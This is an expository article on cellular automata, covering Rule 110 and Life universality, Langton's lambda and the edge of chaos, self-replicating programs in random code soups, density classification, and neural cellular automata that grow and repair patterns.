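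1. Groups of stationary gliders in the middle of the row represent the current string, with its first symbol on the right.
2. An endless procession of gliders arrives from the right. It spells out the list, and a "leader" precedes each item.
3. When a leader hits the first symbol, the collision erases the symbol. If it was 0, the collision also produces a glider that wipes out the item behind the leader.
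4. If it was 1, the item's gliders turn into "moving data", which pass through the rest of the string without changing it.
5. On the far side, the moving data meet gliders coming from the left, called ossifiers. These collisions turn the moving data into new stationary symbols at the end of the string.

The construction works only if the ossifiers are correctly spaced. One that arrives too early hits the stored symbols instead of the moving data, so Cook calculates the gaps between them from the length of the list.

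### Undecidability and the limits of universality

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will halt. Cook's translation turns any Turing machine into a starting row for Rule 110 that eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts. A general method for predicting whether that sequence will appear would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern in Life whether it will die out.

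Unlike the P-completeness of Rule 110, this result needs no unproved assumption. But it concerns the unlimited future, so it does not limit how fast a method could find a cell's state after a given number of steps. As with the P-completeness theorem, some starting configurations can still be easy to predict. For example, an entirely white row stays white.

A claim of universality also depends on how people translate a problem into a starting configuration and read off the answer. A complicated enough translation may do the computing itself, so Cotler and colleagues require the translation to be simpler than the computation. They found that Rule 110 meets this requirement because the work of encoding and decoding in Cook's proof grows only as a fixed power of the input size. But the proof needs a row with infinitely repeating patterns on both sides. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody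 knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern.

Random starts in Life show how much its computing patterns depend on deliberate design. LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships* gives a census of about three quadrillion objects that had appeared from random starts by October 2022, and gliders make up 99.8% of the travelling patterns. Eight colliding gliders are enough to make a Gosper glider gun, but LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun* dates the first known appearance of one from a random start to November 2022, and that start had been made symmetric. On an infinite random grid, every finite circuit occurs somewhere, but extremely rarely, and debris from its surroundings would probably soon destroy it. Universality thus describes what a rule can do with the right starting configuration, and is a poor guide to what the rule usually does.

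### Wolfram's classes and Langton's λ

Can anyone tell from a rule's typical behaviour, or from its table, whether it can compute? Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata by what they do from random starts. The examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- class 1: all cells end up in the same state (Rule 254);
- class 2: separate patterns remain, which stay still or repeat (Rule 108);
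- class 3: the pattern remains irregular everywhere (Rule 30);
- class 4: complicated localised structures form, and some last a long time (Rule 110).

Wolfram conjectured that class 4 rules are universal. He sorted rules into classes by looking at pictures of the patterns they produce, and some of the early judgements have changed. In 1984 he placed every elementary rule in one of the first three classes, but Rule 110 is now the standard example of class 4. He also conjectured then that a simple algorithm could predict cells in class 3, but he now suspects that no such algorithm exists for Rule 30, a class 3 rule. Class 4 still has no exact definition, so nobody can prove that all its members are universal.

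Christopher Langton looked for a number that anyone could calculate from the rule table. One state, usually 0, counts as "quiescent". If the table has N entries and n of them lead to the quiescent state, then

λ = (N − n) / N.

Five of Rule 110's eight entries lead to 1, so λ = 5/8 = 0.625. For Life there are 2⁹ = 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours. A dead cell has 56 ways to have exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell has 28 ways to have two and 56 to have three. This gives λ = 140/512, or about 0.27.

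Langton ran many randomly chosen two-dimensional rules and found that, on average, those with low λ quickly freeze. As λ increases, the rules first settle into short cycles, then produce long-lived, complicated patterns, and finally become chaotic. With two states, this sequence reverses above λ = 1/2, since exchanging 0 and 1 makes no real difference. Order therefore gives way to chaos at two critical values of λ, one on each side of 1/2.

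These are averages, and individual rules can behave differently. Changing one entry of Rule 110 can produce Rule 108 or Rule 102. Both have λ = 1/2, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Rule 108 in class 2 and Rule 102 in class 3.

### The edge of chaos

Langton proposed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to occur near the critical values, at the "edge of chaos". A computer must both store information and move it. Nothing moves in a frozen automaton, and the disorder in a chaotic one seems likely to destroy whatever is stored. Long-lived structures that can still travel and interact should be most common between these extremes.

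In 1988 Norman Packard tested this idea with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Each cell had two possible states, and its next state depended on its own state and those of the three cells on either side, so each rule table had 128 entries. Each rule had to turn every cell to 1 if more than half the cells started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. The algorithm repeatedly discarded the worst rules and replaced them with recombined and mutated copies of the others. The rules began evenly spread across all values of λ. After 100 generations they clustered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to Packard's estimates of the critical values. Packard concluded that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

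Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, running the algorithm 30 times with 100 rules per run and a ring of 149 cells. In the final generations, the rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were left near Packard's critical values.

They argued that the task favours values of λ near 1/2, because it treats 0 and 1 alike. A rule with a λ well below 1/2 turns most neighbourhoods to 0. From some starting states with a majority of 1s, it reduces the 1s to a minority and then gives the wrong answer. The best rule they tested, which Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed by hand for another purpose, has a λ of exactly 1/2. It scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

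Random mutation and recombination also move a population towards λ = 1/2, because about 16 million times as many of these rules have λ = 1/2 as have λ = 1/4. When Mitchell and colleagues switched off selection, most rules drifted there within ten generations.

They also explained why their results had two peaks instead of one. The evolved rules used one of two shortcuts. Some turned most cells to 0 unless there was a large block of 1s, which they enlarged. Others did the reverse. A λ slightly below 1/2 makes the first strategy safer because the rule is less likely to create a large block of 1s by accident. A λ slightly above 1/2 helps the second.

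Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's results were different. They could not obtain all of his settings, and suspected that his algorithm had features he had not reported. They knew that it penalized rules that resembled each other too closely, but adding a similar mechanism to their own algorithm had little effect.

The failed replication removed the main experimental support for the claim but did not refute it, because a task whose symmetry already determines the best λ cannot show where computation in general is most likely. Very low and very high values of λ still predict simple behaviour, and William Wootters and Langton found evidence of a sharp transition as the number of states grows without limit. For rules with few states and intermediate λ, behaviour varies too much for λ to predict whether a particular rule can compute.

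Even the assumption that chaos prevents computation is doubtful. James Hanson and Crutchfield filtered out the chaotic background of some automata and found travelling particles that no one had detected by eye or with Langton's statistics. Similar particles carry information in automata evolved for the majority task. More recently, researchers have tested a version of the edge-of-chaos idea on language models trained on automata.

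### Self-replicating programs from random code

Somebody had to design the starting configurations of the computers in Life and Rule 110. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random code instead. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The soup is not a cellular automaton, but it also repeats a simple procedure. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte string, runs it for a limited time and splits it back into two programs.

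Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two heads along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or form a loop. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the procedure rewards copying, but a program that happens to contain a loop that copies a byte and moves both heads can replace its partner with a copy of itself. Both copies can then do the same to others.

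The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 epochs, so replicators present at the start could explain few of the takeovers. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

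A follow-up by some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs, so they could distinguish the first appearance of a self-replicator from its spread. They compared the soup with programs made of random bytes, drawn in different proportions:

| Source of programs | Average number tested to find a self-replicator |
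|---|---|
| interacting programs in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program length apart, so each byte lands in the corresponding position in the partner. Random mutation with the last set of proportions was still faster than the soup when it changed only one byte in 200 instead of generating entirely new programs. This may be a fairer comparison, since interactions in the soup change only a few bytes at a time.

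Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-replicators, although it is necessary for them to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces, self-replicators still appeared but did not take over. The fastest random searches, however, relied on people's knowledge of the language. With all bytes equally likely, random search was about six times slower than the soup.

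The choice of language also matters, even among universal languages. SUBLEQ is a universal language with a single instruction. The shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it is 60 bytes long, and they wrote a 25-byte one in a modified version of the language. Either could take over a soup once inserted, but no self-replicator arose from random code in billions of executions. They suspect that the shortest self-replicators in these languages are too long to appear by chance.

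Self-replication is impossible in some universal systems. Cotler and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional automaton that can run any Turing machine, but a machine's head stops as soon as it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. They proved that no active pattern in this automaton can produce an unlimited number of copies of itself. Whether Rule 110 allows self-replication is unknown.

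## How distant cells come to agree

The computers built inside Life and Rule 110 work only from carefully arranged starting configurations. Coherence requires a rule to bring cells that never interact directly into the same state from an arbitrary start. The majority task from the edge-of-chaos experiments, usually called density classification, measures whether a rule can do this and whether the shared state is the correct one.

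As before, the automaton is a ring of two-state cells. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of the three nearest cells on either side. Every cell must end up in the state that was in the majority at the start, and the number of cells, N, is odd to avoid ties. A rule's accuracy is the share of starting configurations from which it brings every cell to the majority state within about 2N steps.

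A computer with a memory would count the 1s. In the automaton, a signal can travel at most three cells per step, so on a ring of 149 cells it needs at least 25 steps to reach the opposite side. The majority is also usually slim. If a coin flip sets each of the 149 cells, the number of 1s is normally between 62 and 87, and on larger rings the proportion of 1s is usually even closer to half.

### Why local voting fails

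An obvious candidate is the rule that gives each cell the majority state of its seven-cell neighbourhood. It fails as soon as a block of four or more 1s meets a block of four or more 0s:

```
… 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 …
```

The last 1 before the boundary has three 1s on its left and three 0s on its right. Its own value makes the vote four to three in favor of 1, so it stays 1. The first 0 stays 0 for the same reason, so the boundary never moves. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das report that the rule's accuracy was zero on random starts with 149, 599 and 999 cells.

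### What the genetic algorithm found

There are 2¹²⁸ rules with this neighbourhood, far too many to test one by one. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) describes a search that began with 100 random rules on a ring of 149 cells. In each generation, the algorithm ran every rule from 100 new starting states. A rule's fitness was the share it classified correctly. The 20 best rules survived unchanged. The algorithm replaced the other 80 with offspring, each made by joining the first part of one survivor's table to the last part of another's and flipping two entries. Each run lasted 100 generations.

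The starting patterns used to measure fitness ranged evenly from almost all 0s to almost all 1s, because early rules made hardly any progress on patterns set by coin flips. The final accuracy tests used coin-flip patterns, so a rule with a fitness of 0.9 could have an accuracy of only 0.6.

The researchers ran the search 300 times. In 11 runs the best rule followed a default strategy, turning nearly every start into the same uniform row and so being right half the time. In 280 runs it used the block-expanding shortcut known from the edge-of-chaos experiments, enlarging any large block of one state and otherwise defaulting to the other. Only nine runs produced the more complicated strategies that Crutchfield and colleagues call particle-based. The table gives the accuracy of typical rules:

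| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| local majority | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| default | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| block-expanding | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| particle-based, first rule | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| particle-based, second rule | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

The block-expanding rule in the table detects runs of seven or more adjacent 1s. In a row set by coin flips, such a run begins at about one cell in 256. A ring of 149 cells therefore has about a 44% chance of containing one, and its presence is some evidence of a majority of 1s. With 999 cells the chance is about 98% whichever state is in the majority, so a run is almost no evidence. The rule had adapted to the smaller ring size used in the search, and on the larger ring it does little better than guessing.

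Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1994), in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, argue that few runs got further because of a loss of symmetry. The task treats 0 and 1 alike, but rules that favour one state gain fitness early on, and their descendants then rarely reach the best strategies. The evenly spread starts also became too easy for the better rules and no longer separated good rules from very good ones.

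### Domains, particles and collisions

The first particle-based rule quickly turns a random start into a few kinds of regular region, or domains: all 0s, all 1s, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. The boundaries between domains are its particles. When 1s lie on the left and 0s on the right, the boundary stands still, as it does under majority voting. When 0s lie on the left and 1s on the right, the boundary splits at once and a checkerboard grows between them. This gives five lasting particles:

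| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1s | 0s | none |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | 1 cell right |
| δ | checkerboard | 0s | 3 cells left |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | 3 cells right |

Suppose that a ring of 149 cells has settled into a block of 60 0s with a block of 89 1s to its right. If we treat the particles as points, the rest of the run is easy to work out:

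1. A checkerboard opens where the 0s meet the 1s. Its left edge, γ, moves through the 0s, and its right edge, μ, moves through the 1s.
2. After 60 steps γ has crossed all the 0s and hits the stationary β on their far side. At that moment μ still has 29 1s ahead of it.
3. The collision of γ and β produces η, which moves right with 1s behind it. The checkerboard is now 120 cells wide.
4. η gains two cells per step on μ and catches it after another 60 steps. Both vanish, and the whole ring is 1.

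If the block of 0s had been larger, μ would have reached β first. That collision produces δ, which spreads 0s in the same way. The rule thus compares the lengths of the two blocks by which collision happens first, without any cell storing a count. The state of the larger block then spreads at three cells per step, the fastest speed the neighbourhood allows.

With more than two blocks, the method is less reliable. Suppose ten 0s followed by twelve 1s lie between two β particles. The γ and μ each hit a β, and the resulting η and δ then meet and form a new β. Based on the speeds in the table, that stretch now has fourteen 1s and eight 0s, so the surplus of 1s has grown from two to six. The stretch still has the correct majority, but its enlarged surplus can outweigh a smaller surplus of 0s elsewhere on the ring.

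Crutchfield and colleagues found two kinds of error. Sometimes the domains that form first have a different majority from the starting row. In one run, a row with 48% 1s condensed into 65 cells of 1s and 44 of 0s. In other runs the domains had the right majority, but blocks of the majority state were isolated inside the other state and disappeared. The second particle-based rule can also fail because its particles move at unequal speeds. In one run, a 64-cell block of 0s replaced an 85-cell block of 1s.

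The rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand behaves much like the first particle-based rule, with left and right exchanged. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself and the cells one and three places to its left, while a cell in state 1 does the same with cells to its right. The rule scored about 0.98 on starts whose proportions of 1s were spread evenly, but Fukś reports in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that it misclassifies about 30% of starts when the two states are nearly balanced. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack later evolved the test starts along with the rules. Their best rule scored 0.863 with 149 cells and 0.804 with 999. It beats the hand-designed rule on small rings, but its accuracy falls faster as the ring grows.

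### Predicting accuracy from particles alone

If the particles carry out the computation, a model containing only particles should predict how accurate a rule is. Crutchfield, Wim Hordijk and colleagues built such models for the first particle-based rule and five of its ancestors. Each model starts with a random set of particles, in the proportions observed once the domains have formed. It then moves the particles in straight lines and looks up the result of each collision, without using the 128-entry rule table.

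| Generation in which the rule appeared | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the particle model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| 18 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| 33 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 64 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The agreement is close, except for the rule of generation 18, which also produces a slow-fading pattern that the model leaves out. But the models do not derive accuracy from the rule table, because their starting proportions come from running the automaton. The test therefore covers only what happens after the particles have formed, and from then on little besides the particles seems to matter.

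Particles also explain the jumps in the table. In generation 8 the checkerboard appeared from some starting patterns but served no purpose. When the researchers altered the two entries in the rule table that sustain it, the rule's fitness stayed at 0.61. By generation 17 the same kind of change reduced accuracy from 0.595 to 0.54, so the checkerboard had become useful. Biologists call this exaptation, the later use of a trait that had no function when it arose. In generation 17 the β particle still drifted to the right at a third of a cell per step, which favoured 1s. In generation 18 the particle stopped drifting, and accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points.

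Domains need not be uniform. Under Rule 18, an elementary automaton that looks random, every second cell in a domain is 0 and the cells between can be 0 or 1. A particle occurs where two domains meet and their alternating 0s don't line up. Particles move at random and annihilate in pairs when they meet, so the seemingly random pattern can be described simply in terms of particles.

### Synchronisation

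In the synchronisation task, the cells must end up alternating together between all 0s and all 1s, whatever their starting states. Either phase is acceptable, so the cells don't have to agree on a fact about the starting pattern, such as which state was in the majority. They still have to remove the boundaries between regions that alternate out of step, and no cell can tell which region is larger. The genetic algorithm found rules for this task too, and Mitchell and colleagues were again able to explain how one of them works in terms of its particles and their collisions.

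### Why no two-state rule is always right

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule classifies every start correctly on rings of every size. To see why, suppose a perfect rule with three neighbours on either side existed. It would have to leave uniform rows unchanged, so seven 0s would give 0 and seven 1s would give 1. It could also never let the majority change between steps. An automaton keeps no record of earlier rows, so if a start with more 1s led to a row with more 0s, the rule would go on to produce all 0s.

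Now consider a single 1 surrounded by 0s. After one step it has become some number of 1s, which the rule table determines, and every possibility leads to a contradiction:

- **It disappears.** Take a ring with one block of 42 1s and seven isolated 1s, with six 0s in each gap. There are 49 1s and 48 0s, and no cell can see two groups at once. The seven isolated 1s disappear, while the block can gain at most three 1s at each end. At most 48 of the 97 cells are then 1, so the majority has changed.
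- **It becomes two or more 1s.** Shorten the block to 40, so that 0s lead by 48 to 47. The isolated 1s add at least seven, while the block loses at most three at each end. At least 48 of the 95 cells are then 1, and the majority has changed again.
- **It remains a single 1, perhaps in another place.** A ring with only one 1 then keeps a 1 forever and never becomes all 0s.

The same argument works for any fixed neighbourhood, with a larger ring. The argument does not limit how often a rule can be right, and it does not rule out a perfect rule whose neighbourhood grows with the ring. *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules* points out that such a rule is no longer local.

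*Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* proves that an automaton must keep the proportion of 1s constant to classify density. It therefore cannot show the result by making every cell in the row the same, unless the cells were all the same already.

### Two rules in succession

Fukś avoided this conflict in 1997 by giving each job to a separate elementary rule. Rule 184 treats 1s as cars and 0s as empty road, and moves each car one place to the right if that place is empty. This spreads the cars out without changing their number. On a ring of L cells, after (L − 2)/2 steps, rounded down, no two adjacent cells are both in the minority state. Rule 232, which gives each cell the majority state among itself and its two nearest neighbours, then fills the ring with the majority state in at most another (L − 1)/2 steps.

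For a ring of seven cells with four 1s, this takes two steps of Rule 184 and three of Rule 232:

```
start      1 1 1 0 0 1 0
Rule 184   1 1 0 1 0 0 1
Rule 184   1 0 1 0 1 0 1
Rule 232   1 1 0 1 0 1 1
Rule 232   1 1 1 0 1 1 1
Rule 232   1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

In the third row, the first and last cells are neighbours on the ring, and they are the only adjacent cells with the same value. That value is the majority value, and Rule 232 enlarges the pair. Local voting is useless from a random start, but it works perfectly once Rule 184 has rearranged the row.

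The task is therefore possible with short-range interaction, since both of these rules look only one cell to either side. But all cells have to change rules at the same moment, and that moment depends on the size of the ring, so something outside the automaton must supply a clock and the ring's length, which are global information. Mathieu Capcarrere and colleagues showed that Rule 184 is enough by itself if an observer may read the result from the kind of adjacent pairs that remain. Stone and Bull (2009), in *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory*, instead gave the cells of Rule 184 a memory, which brought its accuracy close to that of the best rules with three neighbours on either side.

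Changing the connections can also help. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* that local majority voting is always right on certain irregular networks. In one, a single cell receives input from every cell, and the others form a chain in which each copies the cell before it, so the correct answer passes down the line. In another, every cell receives input from all but two of the cells. Neither network is local in the ordinary sense, and nobody knows whether majority voting can succeed on networks of every size if the number of inputs per cell has a fixed limit.

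*Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) gives rules that do classify density on infinite grids of two or more dimensions. The impossibility argument depends on near-ties in which one state leads by a single cell, and a random start on an infinite grid has no such lead.

### Cells trained to agree on a label

Gradient descent can also find rules for density classification. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton for the task on a ring of 50 cells. Each cell holds eight numbers, one of which is its current vote, and sees only its two nearest neighbours. The update rule has just over 2,000 weights. Land and Belew's theorem does not cover such cells, and Singh also excluded starting states within four percentage points of a tie, where the older rules make most of their errors.

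Singh mainly studied what happens when cells interpret signals differently. In the most extreme case, cells in one part of the ring received the hidden numbers from the other part in scrambled order, with the votes reversed. The cells took longer to agree, especially on larger rings, and disagreement lingered at the border between the two parts. A rule trained with varying amounts of scrambling was hardly affected. Singh compares this to human groups with different languages, but reversing the votes is harsher than a language barrier because it makes the signals misleading rather than just unintelligible.

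In other automata, the cells agree on what shape they form, which depends on their arrangement as well as their number. In the self-classifying digits of 2020, the cells of a handwritten digit exchange signals until they agree on which digit it is. Walker, Palm and colleagues implemented the idea in hardware for flat shapes in *Physical Neural Cellular Automata for 2D Shape Classification* (2022). Sebastian Risi's group then extended it to three dimensions in work published in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

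*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Moreno, Faina and colleagues, 2025) describes cubes that each contain a small processor and a coloured light. Every brick runs the same neural network and exchanges numbers only with the bricks attached to its six faces. No brick is given its position. Each brick's state includes 20 hidden numbers for memory and signalling, and a score for each of seven labels: plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar and boat.

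In simulation the accuracy was 98.97%, ranging from 99.71% for chairs to 85.04% for houses, of which there were only six examples. These figures come from the same 487 shapes used for training, so they do not measure how well the rule handles new ones. Moreno and colleagues also built four shapes from real bricks, using 26 to 197 for each, and ran each shape three times. All the bricks reached the right label in every run, within about three minutes. According to Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks*, a version also trained to detect missing neighbours still classified shapes with 98.9% accuracy.

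The evidence on new shapes is limited to four altered designs. The bricks correctly identified a table with five short legs, a boat with its bridge off-centre and a smaller plane, but they labelled a smaller table a chair. Their hidden numbers suggest how they tell tables from chairs. In a chair, the bricks first label the seat and backrest as separate tables, and then a signal spreads from the backrest until they all switch to "chair". A smaller table has fewer bricks to carry such cues.

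Risi told Scientific American that the appeal of local self-organisation is that "you don't have one failure point". This held for the plane and the boat, which lost little accuracy even when 15% of their bricks stopped communicating. But in the guitar, one failed brick in the neck can cut the body off from the head, so the two parts can no longer agree.

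## How cells form and repair a pattern

Density classification requires all cells to end up in the same state, whereas the cells of an embryo have to end up in different states, arranged in the right places, although they share the same genes. Alan Turing suggested in 1952 that chemicals could produce such arrangements by reacting with one another and diffusing through the tissue. This is surprising because diffusion on its own evens out differences, as when ink spreads through water. In *Self-Organising Textures*, Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) trace trained cellular automata directly back to Turing's equations.

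### Turing's two chemicals

Let u and v be the concentrations of two chemicals at each point of a tissue. They change according to

∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u
∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v.

The functions f and g give the rates at which reactions produce or destroy each chemical, and Dᵤ and Dᵥ give how fast each one diffuses. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how the concentration at a point differs from that of its surroundings. It is positive in a dip and negative at a peak, so diffusion fills dips and lowers peaks. On a grid, a cell's Laplacian depends only on the cell and its neighbours, so a step-by-step simulation of the equations is a cellular automaton with continuous states.

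Suppose the chemicals are evenly mixed and the reactions balance, so that f = g = 0. Small deviations a and b from this mixture then follow

∂a/∂t = fᵤa + fᵥb + Dᵤ∇²a
∂b/∂t = gᵤa + gᵥb + Dᵥ∇²b,

where fᵤ is the effect of a little extra u on the rate f, and likewise for the other three coefficients. Without diffusion, the deviations die out if fᵤ + gᵥ is negative and fᵤgᵥ − fᵥgᵤ is positive.

Any small disturbance is a sum of waves of different lengths, and each can be studied separately. For a wave cos(kx), whose length is 2π/k, the Laplacian simply multiplies by −k². Diffusion therefore replaces fᵤ with fᵤ − Dᵤk² and gᵥ with gᵥ − Dᵥk². Their sum becomes even more negative, so the first stability condition still holds. The second expression becomes

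h = DᵤDᵥk⁴ − (Dᵥfᵤ + Dᵤgᵥ)k² + (fᵤgᵥ − fᵥgᵤ),

and the wave grows if h is negative. The first and last terms are positive, so the middle one has to outweigh them. This happens for some value of k exactly when

Dᵥfᵤ + Dᵤgᵥ > 2√(DᵤDᵥ(fᵤgᵥ − fᵥgᵤ)).

As an example, take these four coefficients, with fᵤ and fᵥ in the top row and gᵤ and gᵥ below:

```
1    −1
2    −1.5
```

The first chemical promotes both itself and the second, while the second suppresses both. Without diffusion the mixture is stable, because 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 is negative and 1 × (−1.5) − (−1) × 2 = 0.5 is positive. If the first chemical diffuses at speed 1 and the second at speed d, the condition for a growing wave is d − 1.5 > 2√(0.5d), which holds only if d is greater than 4.5.

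If the second chemical diffuses ten times as fast as the first, h = 10k⁴ − 8.5k² + 0.5. h is negative when k² lies between about 0.064 and 0.786, so waves with lengths between about 7 and 25 grow and all others fade. The fastest-growing wave has a length of about 12 and doubles in height every 2.4 units of time.

The pattern forms because the suppressor diffuses faster than the first chemical. Where the first chemical is slightly more concentrated, it produces more of itself and of its suppressor. Much of the suppressor spreads outward, so too little stays at the peak to stop its growth, but enough reaches the surroundings to prevent other peaks there. Very long waves don't grow because diffusion is too slow to separate the chemicals over that distance, and very short ones don't because diffusion flattens the peaks of the first chemical as well.

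The reactions and the speeds of diffusion thus determine the spacing of the peaks, although no cell measures a distance. The spacing is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a short calculation gives its approximate value. That calculation is valid only while the deviations from balance are small. The behavior of f and g further from balance determines whether spots, stripes or a maze form, and the random starting disturbance determines where each peak appears.

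### Growing a lizard from one cell

Biologists usually work in the opposite direction from Turing's equations, starting with a pattern and looking for the rule that produces it. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), neural cellular automata arose after the developmental biologist Michael Levin wrote to Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues used gradient descent to find update rules that grow a chosen picture from a single cell.

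One of the standard targets is a lizard emoji. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, rebuilt this automaton with a lizard measuring 40 by 40 cells on a grid of 72 by 72. Each step works as follows:

1. **State.** Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Three are its colour and the fourth, alpha, is its opacity. The other 12 are hidden channels with no assigned meaning, which the cells can use for memory and signals.
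2. **Perception.** Three fixed filters process each channel. One passes on the cell's own value. The other two, called Sobel filters, estimate how the value changes from left to right and from top to bottom. The left-to-right filter adds up the three neighbours on the right with weights 1, 2 and 1 and subtracts the same sum for the left. This gives 16 × 3 = 48 numbers.
3. **Calculation.** A small network with 128 ReLU neurons turns the 48 numbers into 16 outputs. All cells share its roughly 8,300 weights.
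4. **Change.** The outputs are the amounts to add to the cell's 16 channels. The last layer's weights start at zero, so an untrained automaton does nothing.
5. **Timing.** Each cell makes its change only with a certain probability, 0.5 in the original work, and otherwise stays as it is.
6. **Survival.** If neither a cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an alpha above 0.1, all 16 channels of the cell become zero. The pattern can therefore grow only outwards from living cells.

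Niklasson and colleagues give two reasons for updating cells at random times. Simultaneous updates would require a clock that all cells share, and with simultaneous updates, identical cells in identical surroundings would stay identical forever.

Training starts with one living cell and runs the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96. The loss is the average squared difference between the four visible channels and the target picture. Backpropagation then treats the run as a network with one layer per step, all with the same weights. If s(t) is the configuration at step t and T the last step, the derivative for a weight w adds up its effects at every step:

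∂L/∂w = Σ ∂L/∂s(t+1) · ∂s(t+1)/∂w, for t = 0 to T − 1.

In the last factor, s(t) is held fixed. A wrong colour at the tip of the lizard's tail can change the rule because of what cells near the centre did dozens of steps earlier. Training therefore shapes the hidden signals, even though the loss does not include them.

During training, the computer has to keep the intermediate steps in memory. Spitznagel and Keuper needed 14.3 gigabytes to train on a single image of 256 by 256 cells for 128 steps, and training on a 512 by 512 image needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card had.

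### Why the first patterns fell apart

Automata trained in this way grew the right picture, but many could not keep it. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran them for longer, some patterns grew uncontrollably across the grid, some decayed, and a few were almost stable. The loss compared the picture with the target only once, after 64 to 96 steps, so a rule that formed the lizard and then kept changing it could satisfy the loss as well as a rule that kept it stable.

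The remedy was a sample pool, a store of configurations from earlier runs. Masumori and colleagues used a pool of 1,024. Each round of training takes eight configurations from the pool, runs each for another 64 to 96 steps, adjusts the weights and puts the results back. A configuration may go through many rounds, so the rule has to keep the lizard intact for far longer than a single run. In each round, the configuration with the highest loss among the eight is replaced by a single cell so that the rule can still grow the lizard from scratch.

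For still stronger repair, Mordvintsev and colleagues damaged some of the configurations before running them. The three kinds of training gave different results:

| Training | What the loss rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| single cell only | the right picture after 64 to 96 steps | grows, then often explodes or decays |
| with sample pool | keeping the picture over many rounds | stays stable and often repairs some damage |
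| with pool and damage | also restoring erased parts | repairs much more, especially in the middle |

The automata in the second row could repair some damage even though nobody had deliberately damaged them during training. This is probably because the pool contains flawed lizards. The rule is imperfect and the timing random, so small errors keep appearing, and a rule that does not correct them will eventually lose the picture. Masumori and colleagues suggest that learning to maintain a shape turns it into an attractor, a state the automaton returns to even from some damaged versions. Training with damage would then widen the range of damage it can repair instead of creating the ability to repair. The team did not test this directly, as all their automata had been trained with damage.

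### What the cells do during a repair

Masumori and colleagues trained eight automata to form a picture of a lizard and let each settle for 1,000 steps. The picture then looks still, but the hidden channels keep changing. The ten most active cells change about a hundred times as much per step as the average cell. These fluctuations continue even when every cell updates at every step, so random timing does not cause them. The attractor is therefore a range of similar configurations that the automaton keeps moving through.

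The researchers then erased all cells within five cells of a chosen point. The automaton took hundreds of steps to return to its usual range, and some distant cells changed most only after a delay. To test whether distant cells help repair the wound, the researchers drew a larger circle around it and blocked only those updates outside the circle that changed the channels by 0.01 or less on average. Repair was significantly worse until the circle had a radius of 14 cells, which included about 74% of the living cells.

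Small adjustments far from the wound therefore matter. The figure of 74% is less certain, because a test on eight automata could miss a weak effect at larger distances. The experiment also does not prove that the fluctuations themselves help, because blocking them also stopped any small updates that were part of the repair.

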